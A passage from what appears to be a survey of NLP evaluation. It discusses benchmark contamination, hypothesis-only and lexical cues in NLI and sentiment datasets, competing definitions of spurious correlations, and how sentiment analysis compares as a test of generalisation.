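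2. They measured how probable a model finds the least likely words in each item, since text from the training data tends to contain fewer surprises. For OLMo 3 32B, the first two rounds of ANLI looked the most familiar. Qwen showed no such pattern.
3. They searched OLMo's public training data for exact runs of 13 words. They found premises from 72% and 71% of the items in ANLI's first two rounds, but from only 21% of MNLI items. Among hypotheses of at least 13 words, they found no more than 4% in either dataset.

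The first two rounds of ANLI take their passages from Wikipedia, so OLMo's training data probably included the passages but not the benchmark itself. Performance suffered most on ANLI, the dataset with the more familiar premises.

The researchers then compared the loss on items whose premise they had found with the loss on the rest. Four open models, four datasets and five kinds of damage gave 80 comparisons. In seven, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero, and the differences went in both directions. Chance alone would produce about four such results if the comparisons were independent, so the test gives no good evidence that familiar premises help.

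However, finding a premise in the training data does not show that the model memorised the item, because reading a Wikipedia passage doesn't teach a model the label of a hypothesis someone later wrote about it. The search found the hypotheses of only 10 to 18 items per task, too few for the same comparison. It covered the training data of OLMo 2 because the index for OLMo 3 was not yet available.

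Exact matching can miss reworded copies. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched OLMo 3's training data for tasks equivalent to those in two programming benchmarks. A filter that matches runs of 13 words would have removed only 6.09% of the confirmed duplicates for one benchmark and 0.10% for the other. Programming tasks are easy to restate, so the figures for NLI pairs could be quite different.

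The same study shows that contamination can also raise accuracy on items a model was not trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 on reworded copies of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, but not on a related benchmark. The model scored close to chance on the related benchmark, which makes this a weak comparison. An LLM that read MNLI's training pairs could likewise have learned their cues without memorising any test pair. The same contaminated data could then lead to both recall and shortcut learning.

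### New items with and without the cues

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested for the cues' effect on MNLI itself by using a hypothesis-only classifier to split the pairs into easy and hard, as described earlier for SNLI. When the nouns were removed, OLMo 3 32B's score fell 7.5 points less on the easy pairs than on the hard ones. When only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes words such as "not" and "never", its score fell more on the easy pairs. Qwen and the smaller OLMo model showed the same pattern.

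The hosted models did not. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy pairs without nouns, and DeepSeek did reliably better on easy pairs only when the premise was missing. Mistral and Grok showed no reliable difference. The results therefore don't prove either that these models use hypothesis cues on MNLI or that they don't remember the dataset.

New items allow a more direct test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, and two LLMs outside the study wrote the hypotheses. For the MNLI-style pairs, these LLMs followed MNLI's annotation instructions and received examples from its training set. For the cue-free pairs, their instructions ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those whose labellers all agreed with the intended label. This left 168 MNLI-style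 pairs, 148 cue-free pairs and 52 pairs of sentences from two versions of the same Wikipedia article, 368 in total.

The MNLI hypothesis-only classifier was right on 65.5% of the MNLI-style pairs and 41.9% of the cue-free ones, compared with 54.3% on MNLI itself. The table shows each LLM's retention on the two styles.

| Model | No nouns: MNLI style | No nouns: cue-free | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
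|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

When nouns were removed, all eight models retained more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free pairs. When only nouns and verbs were kept, the seven models tested retained more on the cue-free pairs. Recall can't explain this reversal, because the pairs did not exist when the models were trained. It would be expected if the models had relied on cues in words such as "not" for the MNLI-style pairs, since those words remain when nouns are removed but are lost when only nouns and verbs are kept.

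But the cue-free hypotheses are also longer. If they contain more nouns and verbs, removing the nouns would lower scores on them more, and keeping only nouns and verbs would lower scores less, even if no model used a cue. A comparison within the MNLI-style pairs helps address this problem. When nouns were removed, scores fell 11 to 28 points less on the pairs the hypothesis-only classifier got right than on the others, and the difference was reliable for seven of the eight models. Together, the results are good evidence that current LLMs can use MNLI's cues when words are removed from the text.

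These results are weaker evidence about undamaged text. On intact cue-free pairs, every LLM scored between 93% and 98%, so the models could answer correctly without the cues. The absolute scores are also uncertain because most pairs had a single annotator, none of the annotators was a native English speaker, and each task used only one prompt template.

### Answering from background knowledge

Damaging the input can barely change a model's score even when the hypothesis contains no usable cue. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies evidence passages with each question. A classifier that received only the question answered 64.5% of recent test questions correctly, slightly below the 64.9% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

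As the passages got worse, most models increasingly answered "yes", so the researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a model gives a higher "yes" score to a randomly chosen question whose answer is "yes" than to one whose answer is "no", and it is 50% by chance. With no evidence, five LLMs retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC on BioASQ, compared with 26% to 51% on MNLI without the premise. When only nouns and verbs remained, they retained 83% to 96% on BioASQ and 38% to 47% on MNLI.

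Biomedical knowledge is the most likely reason. However, the comparison favours BioASQ, because the researchers damaged only the passages in BioASQ but both sentences in MNLI. BioASQ questions are also about real findings that a model may have read about elsewhere, so using that knowledge would be a sensible way to answer them outside a benchmark.

In NLI, answering from background knowledge can be a mistake even when the hypothesis is true. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, studied LLMs that judge a hypothesis by whether it is "attested", meaning that the training text supports it. They couldn't search that text, so they asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. The measure therefore relies on the model's own answers and doesn't distinguish memorised sentences from inferred facts.

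Their main dataset pairs short statements about the same two names. For example, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The researchers replaced each premise with an unrelated statement about the same names, such as that Bush resided in Texas, so the hypothesis should no longer follow. GPT-3.5 still answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the hypotheses it considered true and 18.8% of the others. LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B were also about twice as likely to make this mistake when they considered the hypothesis true. In a manual check, 9.6% of the new premises did entail the hypothesis by accident, too few to explain GPT-3.5's errors. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true only lowered the two rates to 39.0% and 17.6%.

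McKenna and colleagues also swapped the names for other real ones of the same type, which keeps the label but breaks the link to known facts. When the replacements were common names, GPT-3.5's recall, the share of true entailments it found, fell from 92.3% to 55.3%, while its precision rose from 62.4% to 68.8%. Half of the pairs are entailments, so these figures imply that its accuracy fell only from about 68% to 65%. The original names had mostly made the model answer "entailment" more often, whether or not that was right.

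The effect is much clearer when the facts and the labels disagree. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and a model that relies on known facts labels this pair correctly. It also predicts entailment for the reversed pair, which is wrong because owning a company doesn't entail having bought it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where its beliefs matched the label and 10.8 on pairs where they didn't. Such knowledge might also explain why some LLMs did well on ANLI without the premise, since many ANLI hypotheses are about people and places in Wikipedia.

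Knowledge about language can have a similar effect without any memorised fact. "Whisper" entails "talk", and "talk" is also the more common word, because general words tend to be more common than specific ones. A model could therefore predict entailment by checking whether the second word is more common than the first. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, split the dataset by whether this rule gives the right answer. LLaMA-3-8B had an AUC of 74.0% on the pairs that fit the rule and 61.7% on those that didn't. After fine-tuning on another NLI dataset, the figures were 85.2% and 62.5%, so nearly all the improvement was on pairs the rule already solved. Because the rule follows from how people use general and specific words, newly written items would also contain this cue.

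### Reading comprehension without the passage

Question-only tests are harder to interpret for LLMs than for the benchmark-trained models described earlier. In *LASTINGBENCH*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked LLMs multi-hop questions with the passages removed. GPT-4o's answer exactly matched the reference for 41% of the HotpotQA questions without the passages and 69% with them. On MuSiQue, whose questions combine closely connected single-hop questions, the figures were 27% and 51%.

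A model that answers a HotpotQA question correctly without the passage may have seen the question in training, or it may know the facts from Wikipedia, where the passages come from. It may also have guessed, especially if the question asks which of two people was born first. Fang and colleagues treat such answers as a sign that the benchmark leaked into the training data, but removing the passage only shows that the question doesn't require it, not which explanation is correct.

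They also reworded the questions, which should lower the score of a model that has memorised the original wording. The results varied widely. On the 2WikiMQA dataset, Qwen3-8B fell from 83% to 50%, GPT-4o stayed at 72% and Phi-4 rose from 63% to 80%. Memorised wording could explain the fall but not the rise, so changes in difficulty or answer format probably also affected the scores.

A further test used passages rewritten so that the evidence supported a different answer, which a model that follows the passage should give. GPT-4o's exact match on HotpotQA fell from 69% to 45%, which suggests that it often failed to follow the changed text. This still doesn't identify memorised questions, since ordinary knowledge of the original facts would conflict with the new passage in the same way. The procedure also treated a question as leaked if the detecting model failed to answer a reworded version.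 This criterion would include questions that are just difficult, which may help explain why the procedure flagged 71% of HotpotQA.

### Cues added to the text or the prompt

Adding a cue instead of removing words keeps all the information needed for the answer. In the Shortcut Suite, Yuan and colleagues supplemented the HANS examples described earlier with three altered versions of MNLI. One adds an obviously true negation, such as "and green is not red", to the hypothesis. Another repeats a phrase such as "and red is red" five times at various positions, and the third rewrites the premise in the style of the Bible. The intended label stays the same in all three.

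GPT-4 scored 85.6% on ordinary MNLI, 54.3% with the negation, 67.4% with the repeated phrase and 70.0% with the biblical premises. A model that recognised the items and repeated memorised labels should have lost little from a few added words. The 31-point loss with the negation is not all due to a negation shortcut, since the repeated phrase, which is harmless and contains no negation, lowered the score by 18 points. A careful reader might also answer "neutral" because the premise doesn't mention colours. Counting how often the models wrongly answered "contradiction" would give a better estimate of the shortcut's effect.

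The examples in a prompt can introduce their own cues. If a prompt contains four solved NLI pairs and "not" occurs only in the two contradictions, a model might apply that pattern to the test pair. Song and colleagues list shortcuts of this kind based on words, topics, writing style and the position of the answer, as well as a tendency to repeat the examples' most common label. Reordering the same examples can shift performance from near-record to chance level. A researcher can check where a preference comes from by reversing the cue in the examples and leaving the test pair unchanged. If the answer changes, the examples influenced it; otherwise, the preference probably came from training.

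Solved examples don't easily teach a model to handle damaged text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave OLMo 3 32B five solved examples and then tested it on the first round of ANLI with the nouns removed. Retention rose from 23% to 31% whether or not the examples had nouns, so the model seems to have learned the task a little better rather than learned to work without nouns.

Asking for reasoning in the prompt reduces the effect of the added negation. With three solved examples and no reasoning, GPT-4 scored 83.9% on ordinary MNLI and 49.7% with the negation. When the examples included worked reasoning and the model also had to reason, Yuan and colleagues measured 83.0% and 67.3%, which narrows the gap from 34.2 points to 15.7. The reasoning can also contain the shortcut. In one example, the premise says that a manager near a professor recommended some bankers, and the hypothesis says that the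 professor recommended them. Gemini-Pro wrote out its steps, stated that the two sentences were syntactically identical, and concluded that the premise entailed the hypothesis.

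## When a correlation between a word and a label is spurious

Many of the tests described so far assume that a model shouldn't rely on a certain word, such as "not" in an NLI hypothesis. This assumption is more plausible for some words than for others. The three words below each predict a label in a common type of dataset but are misleading in some sentences.

| Word and the label it predicts | Where it points to the right label | Where it misleads |
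|---|---|---|
| "not": contradiction | "The train is late" / "The train is not late" | "The train is early" / "The train is not late" |
| "amazing": positive | "The acting was amazing" | "It is amazing how dull this film is" |
| "Spielberg": positive | "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" | "Spielberg's new film is a bore" |

Replacing Spielberg's name with another director's in either review doesn't change the opinion. Removing "not" from the first pair changes its label from contradiction to entailment, so labelling that pair correctly requires taking the word into account. "Amazing" expresses the whole opinion in one review and almost none of it in the other.

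The Spielberg case comes from *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020). The paper's word-counting classifier gave the name a positive weight because many of the director's films have good reviews. It gave "Seagal", after the martial-arts actor, a larger negative weight than "failure". More capable models have the same weakness. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) reports that a fine-tuned RoBERTa represents "Spielberg" much as it represents words that actually express praise.

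Researchers define "spurious" in different ways, although two people asked by Wang and Culotta which words should determine a label agreed about 96% of the time. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link between the two things. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveyed 287 papers and found that only 4% used a causal definition. The others mostly objected to correlations that fail on new data (44%), are irrelevant to the task (36%), cause harm (28%) or differ from what a person would use (18%), and some gave more than one reason. For example, the word "Spielberg" is irrelevant to the opinion in a review. The word "not" is relevant, but its correlation with the label may fail on new data.

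### The premise that no single word should predict the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature of the input gives any information about the label. With two labels, *p*(*y* | *x*) must be 1/2 for every feature *x*, and with three it must be 1/3. They mostly treat individual words as the features. They argue that every task that tests language understanding should meet this condition.

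Their argument starts from the fact that context can change what any word contributes to a sentence, for example through negation, sarcasm or metaphor, so a competent speaker judges a review by how its words combine. "Amazing" is more common in positive reviews because of how people choose their words. A model that relies on it has learned about word frequencies in reviews, possibly without learning how sentences express an opinion.

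Gardner and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to sort real film reviews should use the word "amazing". Their condition applies to data meant to test understanding and, they presume, to training data. Much of the later disagreement is about whether testing and training require the same data.

### How a bias in data collection creates a correlation

Gardner and colleagues explain how real datasets come to violate the condition by imagining someone drawing examples from an ideal, balanced source. Whenever a certain word appears with a certain label, the person rejects the example with probability *r* and draws another.

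Suppose the ideal source has 200 reviews containing "amazing", of which 100 are positive and 100 negative. If the person rejects a share *r* of the negative ones, 100 × (1 − *r*) of them remain, and the share of positive reviews becomes

*p*(positive | "amazing") = 100 / [100 + 100(1 − *r*)] = 1/(2 − *r*).

The replacement draws add more reviews but don't change this ratio, and the word's overall frequency doesn't affect it either. The share of reviews containing the word that are positive is 0.5 when *r* = 0, 1/1.5 (about 0.67) when *r* = 0.5, and 1 when *r* = 1.

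Collecting more data in the same way does not help. Among *n* reviews containing the word, the observed share has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra square, apparently by mistake, but the paper's significance test doesn't use that formula.) With *r* = 0.5 and *n* = 900, the standard deviation is √(0.222/900), or about 0.016, so the observed share will be close to 0.67, and a larger sample will only bring it closer.

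Gardner and colleagues' model describes the outcome of people's habits when writing datasets, and they don't claim that people follow its procedure. It suits SNLI, whose workers often used "not" when they needed a contradiction. It suits film reviews less well, because nobody rejected negative reviews containing "amazing" and no balanced source of reviews ever existed. Calling the correlation a bias in data collection assumes that the word and the label would otherwise be unrelated, which is the point in dispute.

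### A significance test for single words

The same framework leads to a test of whether a word's link with a label is stronger than chance would produce. If *p̂* is the observed share of a word's occurrences that have the label, and *p*₀ is the share expected without a correlation, then

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √[*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*].

For SNLI's three labels, *p*₀ is 1/3. Suppose two words each occur with one label 40% of the time, the first in 900 occurrences and the second in 2,500:

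- first word: *z* = (0.400 − 0.333) / √(0.222/900) = 4.2
- second word: *z* = (0.400 − 0.333) / √(0.222/2,500) = 7.1

Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words at a significance level of 0.01. Chance alone would flag about 280 of them, so they divided 0.01 by the number of words, which raises the threshold to a *z* of about 5. At this threshold, a word with 100 occurrences must appear with a given label about 57% of the time, while a word with 10,000 needs only about 36%. If two words with these counts each appear with the label 40% of the time, only the more frequent one passes. Pointwise mutual information, the measure used in the earlier SNLI study, is log(0.4/0.333) for both words, so it can't separate them without an added rule for rare words.

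The test flagged many more words in SNLI than the earlier study had suggested, including very common ones. "For" and "to" had the highest *z* for neutral hypotheses, which fits the purpose clauses that workers added to those hypotheses. "There" had the highest *z* for entailment.

A high *z* is evidence that a correlation exists, but it doesn't measure the correlation's strength. In the two-label case, a word with *r* = 0.1 has a share of only 0.53, yet the test will usually flag it once it has well over 9,000 occurrences. The number of flagged words also depends on dataset size. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer in a random 24% of SNLI's training data than in the whole, although the same workers wrote both. A small dataset may therefore seem free of artefacts just because it is small. The test also treats occurrences as independent, so *z* is too high when one worker has reused a phrase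 many times.

Gardner and colleagues tested whether weak correlations affect models by giving single-word inputs to ALBERT, an encoder trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* with the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher for the high-*z* words by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For RoBERTa trained on RTE, which has about a hundredth as much data, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. The models had therefore learned the correlations, but one-word inputs are so unnatural that the result is weak evidence of how much these words matter in a full pair.

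*UNMASK* applies a similar test to a model's answers on real examples. It takes examples that contain the cue but whose correct label differs from the one the cue predicts, and measures how often the model wrongly gives the label the cue predicts. It then compares this rate with how often the model gives that label when the cue is absent. A significant difference suggests that the model relies on the cue. The difference could also come from other words that often appear with the cue, so the method uses this test only to choose which cues to examine with edited examples.

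*Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) describes a program that builds a dataset in batches. Before adding each batch, the program identifies biased features, which are those that predict a label in the data accepted so far, and leaves out new examples that contain them.

### When edits remove a correlation

Gardner and colleagues also asked when small edits, like those described earlier for contrast sets, produce data in which no single word correlates with the label. They define a word's edit sensitivity *s* as the probability that the label changes, given that the word is in the edited text. Under strong independence assumptions, the edited texts lack the correlation in three cases: the original data had none, every feature is changed, or *s* is 1/2. The first case needs no edits and the second is impractical for language, so they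 advise changing the label about half the time.

When *r* = 0.5 in the example above, 150 reviews remain, 100 positive and 50 negative. Suppose the editors always leave "amazing" in place.

| Labels that the edits change | Edited reviews (positive / negative) | Originals and edits together (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 / 50 | 200 / 100 |
| half of each label | 75 / 75 | 175 / 125 |
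| all | 50 / 100 | 150 / 150 |

The best share of labels to change depends on whether researchers will train a model on the edited reviews alone or together with the originals. In the edited reviews alone, which are all the proposition covers, changing half the labels removes the correlation and changing all of them reverses it. If the model trains on both sets, as in Kaushik and colleagues' work on film reviews, changing every label removes the correlation and changing half does not.

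The edits in two of the contrast sets partly fit the proposition. In the original BoolQ questions, many words predicted the answer "yes". For the median word, the edits changed the answer about 43% of the time, and almost no words in the edited questions correlated significantly with the answer. In IMDb, every edit changed the label, and the correlations looked much the same overall before and after editing. This could be because the correlations of unchanged words reversed direction without weakening.

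Gardner and colleagues admit that human editors can't meet the independence assumptions. An editor reversing an opinion will change "amazing" more often than "film", so which words change depends on whether the label changes. Gardner and colleagues offer the result as a guide for monitoring edits during collection, not as a guarantee.

### Predicting the label and affecting the label

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, questions the premise that all words that predict a label have the same status. He calls a word uninformative if knowing that it occurs doesn't help predict the label. He distinguishes this from counterfactual invariance, which means that replacing the word never changes the label.

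His example uses short restaurant reviews made of a dish, a verb and an adjective, such as "The pizza was delicious". Suppose 80% of the pizza reviews are positive and 80% of the sushi reviews are negative. "Pizza" then predicts a positive label, but replacing it with "sushi" never changes the opinion. Now suppose the reviews are evenly divided among "was delicious", "wasn't bland", "was bland" and "wasn't delicious". Each verb and adjective occurs equally often with both labels, so none of them predicts the label on its own. Yet changing just the verb or just the adjective always reverses the opinion.

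Such an even division is very unlikely in practice. Suppose half of the reviews are positive, and that people use a negation in 10% of the positive reviews and 30% of the negative ones. A review with a negation is then negative 75% of the time. If favourable adjectives occur in 90% of the positive reviews and 30% of the negative ones, a review with one is positive 75% of the time. For both to be uninformative, people would have to use negations equally often in positive and negative reviews, and likewise favourable adjectives. Ordinary writing therefore violates the competency condition even when the data collection is sound.

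Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words that predict the label even though changing them would not change it. For example, "pizza" could stop predicting praise on a website whose users prefer sushi, while "delicious" is likely to be positive on any website. A word can have either property without the other, and counting how often words and labels occur together measures only whether a word predicts the label, so identifying these words requires knowledge of the task.

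*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines a model as invariant to a property of a text, such as the presence of a particular word, if changing that property would not change the model's prediction. Researchers rarely have versions of the same text that differ only in that property, so the paper derives conditions that they can check on ordinary data. The right condition depends on whether the label influenced the text or the text influenced the label.

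In a film review, the writer's opinion influences the text. Suppose 80 of 100 reviews that name Spielberg are positive, compared with 50 of 100 others. A perfect model answers "positive" 80 times for the first group and 50 times for the second, so forcing the two rates to be equal would create errors. The rates should instead be equal among truly positive reviews, and also among truly negative ones. A model can meet this condition and still change its answer when someone replaces the name in a particular review.

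### Whether balanced data are possible or useful

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that any word can mislead a model but argue against removing every such correlation. They start with four training examples: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the data meet the competency condition. A model can still memorise the four phrases, and it may then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

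If correlations between word pairs and labels are also spurious, the dataset has to be balanced for pairs, so "not good" must appear in as many positive examples as negative ones. The same reasoning applies to longer combinations. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, nothing is left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing up to some intermediate length would remove all the shortcuts and still leave enough to learn from.

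Gardner and colleagues could reply that they ask for balance only among simple features and expect the meaning to be in the combinations. But they concede that the choice of what counts as simple is somewhat arbitrary, and their argument also applies to phrases, since sarcasm can reverse "very good" just as it can reverse "good".

The second objection is that balanced data would remove useful knowledge. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows only that someone received one can reasonably assume they were pleased. In a fully balanced dataset, the person would be unhappy half the time, and a model could not learn this default. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they don't want models to rely on. The objection is strongest for training data. A test may reasonably include many unusual cases, since it is meant to check whether a model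 will abandon a default when the text contradicts it.

They recommend three alternatives to balancing: training on more examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, using fewer training examples from the benchmark, and letting models decline to answer. They gave a RoBERTa model trained on SST-2 a sentence saying that a film, to the writer's "great surprise", was different from what the writer expected. The sentence doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant, but the model labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence. Methods for tracing the answer to individual words all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential. One sentence can't establish how common the problem is, but the model had only two labels, and neither could mark the sentence as unclear.

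### Necessary and sufficient words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, propose a finer division based on two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity applies to an example that contains the word and has the label. It is the probability that the label would change if another word that fits the context replaced it.
- The probability of sufficiency applies to an example that has neither the word nor the label. It is the probability that adding the word would produce the label.

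One definition of a word's spuriousness is 1 minus its probability of sufficiency, averaged over contexts. Spurious words fall into two groups. Some, such as a director's name, also have a low probability of necessity, so they are irrelevant to the label. Others, such as "not", are often necessary without being sufficient. If the premise is "The train is late", the hypothesis "The train is not late" needs "not" to contradict it, but adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis won't reliably produce a contradiction. High word overlap is in the same group as "not", because changing one of the shared words in an entailed hypothesis usually breaks the entailment.

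Joshi and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the definition. Because context can modify the effect of any word, almost every word is spurious to some degree, which brings back much of the competency premise. The distinction between the two groups is the useful part because it predicts what different tests and remedies will do.

For an irrelevant word, a researcher can replace it and check that the model's answer stays the same. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this an invariance test. The test doesn't suit "not", because replacing it should change the answer. A researcher can instead keep the cue and change the rest of the example, but this introduces new difficulties. For example, RoBERTa-large, trained on MNLI, was right on 56.2% of the non-entailed examples in HANS, but on 93.6% of the non-entailed MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words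 also occur in the premise. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to constructions in HANS that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives. Overlap is also less complete in some of the MNLI pairs, which may make them easier.

Balancing the training data also has different effects on the two groups of cues. Joshi and colleagues added two exclamation marks to some MNLI hypotheses as an irrelevant cue. After training on balanced data, RoBERTa-large did about equally well on pairs with and without the marks. But after training on high-overlap pairs with balanced labels, it did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailed ones. High-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. An entailment with high overlap may depend on "whole week" meaning the same as "entire week", while one with low overlap may depend on knowing that northern Canada is cold.

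They then tried to erase each cue from the model's internal representations. Erasing the exclamation mark cue barely affected accuracy, but erasing overlap lowered it sharply on non-entailed pairs with high overlap. To combine a cue with other evidence, a model has to represent the cue. This may also explain why overlap became easier to extract after training with a product of experts, as described earlier.

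### The three words again

The table applies each account to the three words. Joshi and colleagues don't discuss "amazing", so that entry follows from their definitions.

| Account | "Not" | "Amazing" | "Spielberg" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | spurious if it predicts the label by itself | the same | the same |
| Eisenstein | affects the label, so not spurious in the causal sense | the same | spurious, since changing it leaves the opinion unchanged |
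| Schwartz and Stanovsky | genuine evidence that can mislead | a useful default that context can override | no genuine link with the opinion |
| Joshi and colleagues | often necessary, not sufficient | necessary where little else expresses the opinion, not always sufficient | irrelevant |

A competent reader of a film review may use "not" and "amazing" together with the words around them, but should ignore the director's name when the review states an opinion. If the opinion is unclear, the director's record could support a guess about what the writer thought, but that guess would rely on knowledge about films, and the review itself would still be ambiguous.

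The correlation between "not" and the contradiction label in SNLI can be harmful even if "not" is classified as legitimate evidence. Joshi and colleagues point out that the correlation has two causes, the meaning of the word and the crowd workers' habit of negating the premise. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* states that negation is not correlated with contradiction in text produced under more natural conditions. If so, the workers' habit would explain nearly all of the correlation. But how often negation occurs with contradiction depends on how researchers pair sentences. Pairing each sentence with its own negation would make "not" a perfect sign of contradiction, while pairing sentences at random would make most pairs neutral, with or without the word.

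## Sentiment analysis compared as a test of generalisation

Models usually lose much less accuracy on sentiment data from a new source than on new NLI, paraphrase or reading comprehension data. The smaller drop could mean that models capture the meaning of opinions better than they capture inferences, or only that people praise and complain in much the same words across sources.

The table compares the tasks on five points relevant to testing generalisation. The last row gives a strong model's score on the source it was trained on, followed by its average score on other sources. The scores for the first three tasks come from *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which used the encoder ELECTRA-large. Those for reading comprehension come from *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which used T5-large.

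| | Sentiment analysis | NLI | Paraphrase | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the label depends on | one text | the relation between premise and hypothesis | the relation between two sentences | the question and the passage together |
| Main source of the known cues | ordinary usage and the topics of reviews | the writing task set for crowdworkers | the way researchers collect the pairs | questions written with the passage in view |
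| Do labels keep their meaning across datasets? | positive and negative do, neutral does not | often not for neutral and contradiction | unclear, since "same meaning" has no fixed boundary | mostly, apart from how long an answer should be |
| Natural shifts available | many: product, cuisine, website, length | genres within MNLI, and a few other datasets | few | several sources of passages and questions |
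| Room for error | 97.3%, then 94.7% | 89.3%, then 76.9% | 89.8%, then 77.2% (QQP) | F1 of 93.1%, then 50.8% |

### One text instead of two

The hypothesis-only test works for NLI because the label is supposed to depend on two texts, whereas a single review has no second text to withhold. Researchers could delete half of the review, but if the other half contains "the acting is wooden", a model that answers "negative" has still done the task, only on a shorter text.

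A bag-of-words classifier receives a count of each word but not the word order, so its score shows how well a model can do from vocabulary alone. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained one that scored 80.6% on SST-2 and 85.9% on IMDb, compared with 95.6% and 94.3% for RoBERTa. They left the bag-of-words model out of their NLI and reading comprehension experiments because it did so badly on those tasks.

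In a film review, a word like "wooden" is real evidence about the acting, so a high bag-of-words score is not a sign of a flawed sentiment dataset in the way that a high hypothesis-only score can be for an NLI dataset. A lexicon baseline, which uses a fixed list of positive and negative words compiled without reference to the benchmark, helps to separate such evidence from quirks of the data. Unlike a trained bag-of-words classifier, it cannot learn that "Spielberg" goes with praise. If the trained classifier does much better, part of the difference may come from names and topics, but the classifier may also have learned better weights for ordinary opinion words.

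Negation tests check whether a model combines words at all. Suppose a classifier adds up a constant *c* and the weights *g* for "good", *b* for "bad" and *n* for "not", and answers "positive" when the total is above zero. It has to label four short reviews:

- "good" and "not bad" are positive, so *g* + *c* > 0 and *b* + *n* + *c* > 0. Adding these gives *g* + *b* + *n* + 2*c* > 0.
- "bad" and "not good" are negative, so *b* + *c* < 0 and *g* + *n* + *c* < 0. Adding these gives *g* + *b* + *n* + 2*c* < 0.

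No weights can satisfy both conditions, so this kind of classifier gets at least one of the four reviews wrong, however much data it trains on. One that also counts adjacent word pairs can pass by giving "not good" its own weight, but would still fail on "I wouldn't call any of it good". A negation test therefore needs negations at various distances from the opinion word. Passing such a test is evidence that a model handles those constructions, but the model may still rely on single words in reviews without a negation.

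### Where the cues come from

SNLI's crowdworkers had to invent contradictions on demand, and using "not" was a quick way to do it. Reviewers use the word "amazing" without being asked to, so it is disputed whether the word counts as a shortcut. They usually supply the label too, as a star rating. Reviews can still contain accidental cues, such as a director's name or a popular dish, but opinion words carry much of the information about sentiment.

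This difference comes from how researchers collect the text, and it shrinks when crowdworkers write the sentiment examples. For *DynaSent*, Potts, Geiger and colleagues (2020) asked workers to write sentences that would fool a sentiment model. Many found they could attribute an opinion to somebody else and then reject it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". Dozens of sentences follow this pattern, and individual workers also repeated their own tricks.

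Potts and colleagues then gave workers a sentence from a real review to edit. The edited sentences were longer and had a more varied vocabulary, closer to that of ordinary reviews. The test set contains only sentences made this way. Edited sentences can have artefacts too, but the originals at least come from many people who were not trying to fool a model.

### Whether the labels keep their meaning

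A positive review of a kettle and a positive review of a film are positive in the same sense. Potts and colleagues provide a check on this by having five new annotators label each sentence in the development set of the three-label version of SST, the film review dataset.

| Original SST label | Sentences | Most new annotators chose the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 444 | 367 (83%) |
| Negative | 428 | 359 (84%) |
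| Neutral | 229 | 44 (19%) |

Only seven sentences changed from positive to negative or vice versa. Of the neutral sentences, 64 became positive, 57 became negative and 39 became "mixed", which the original scale did not offer. The other 25 had no majority label. Readers may give a sentence the middle score because it expresses no opinion, because it expresses two, or because the opinion is unclear. Three-star reviews, which supply the neutral class in the Yelp and Amazon datasets, are ambiguous in the same way.

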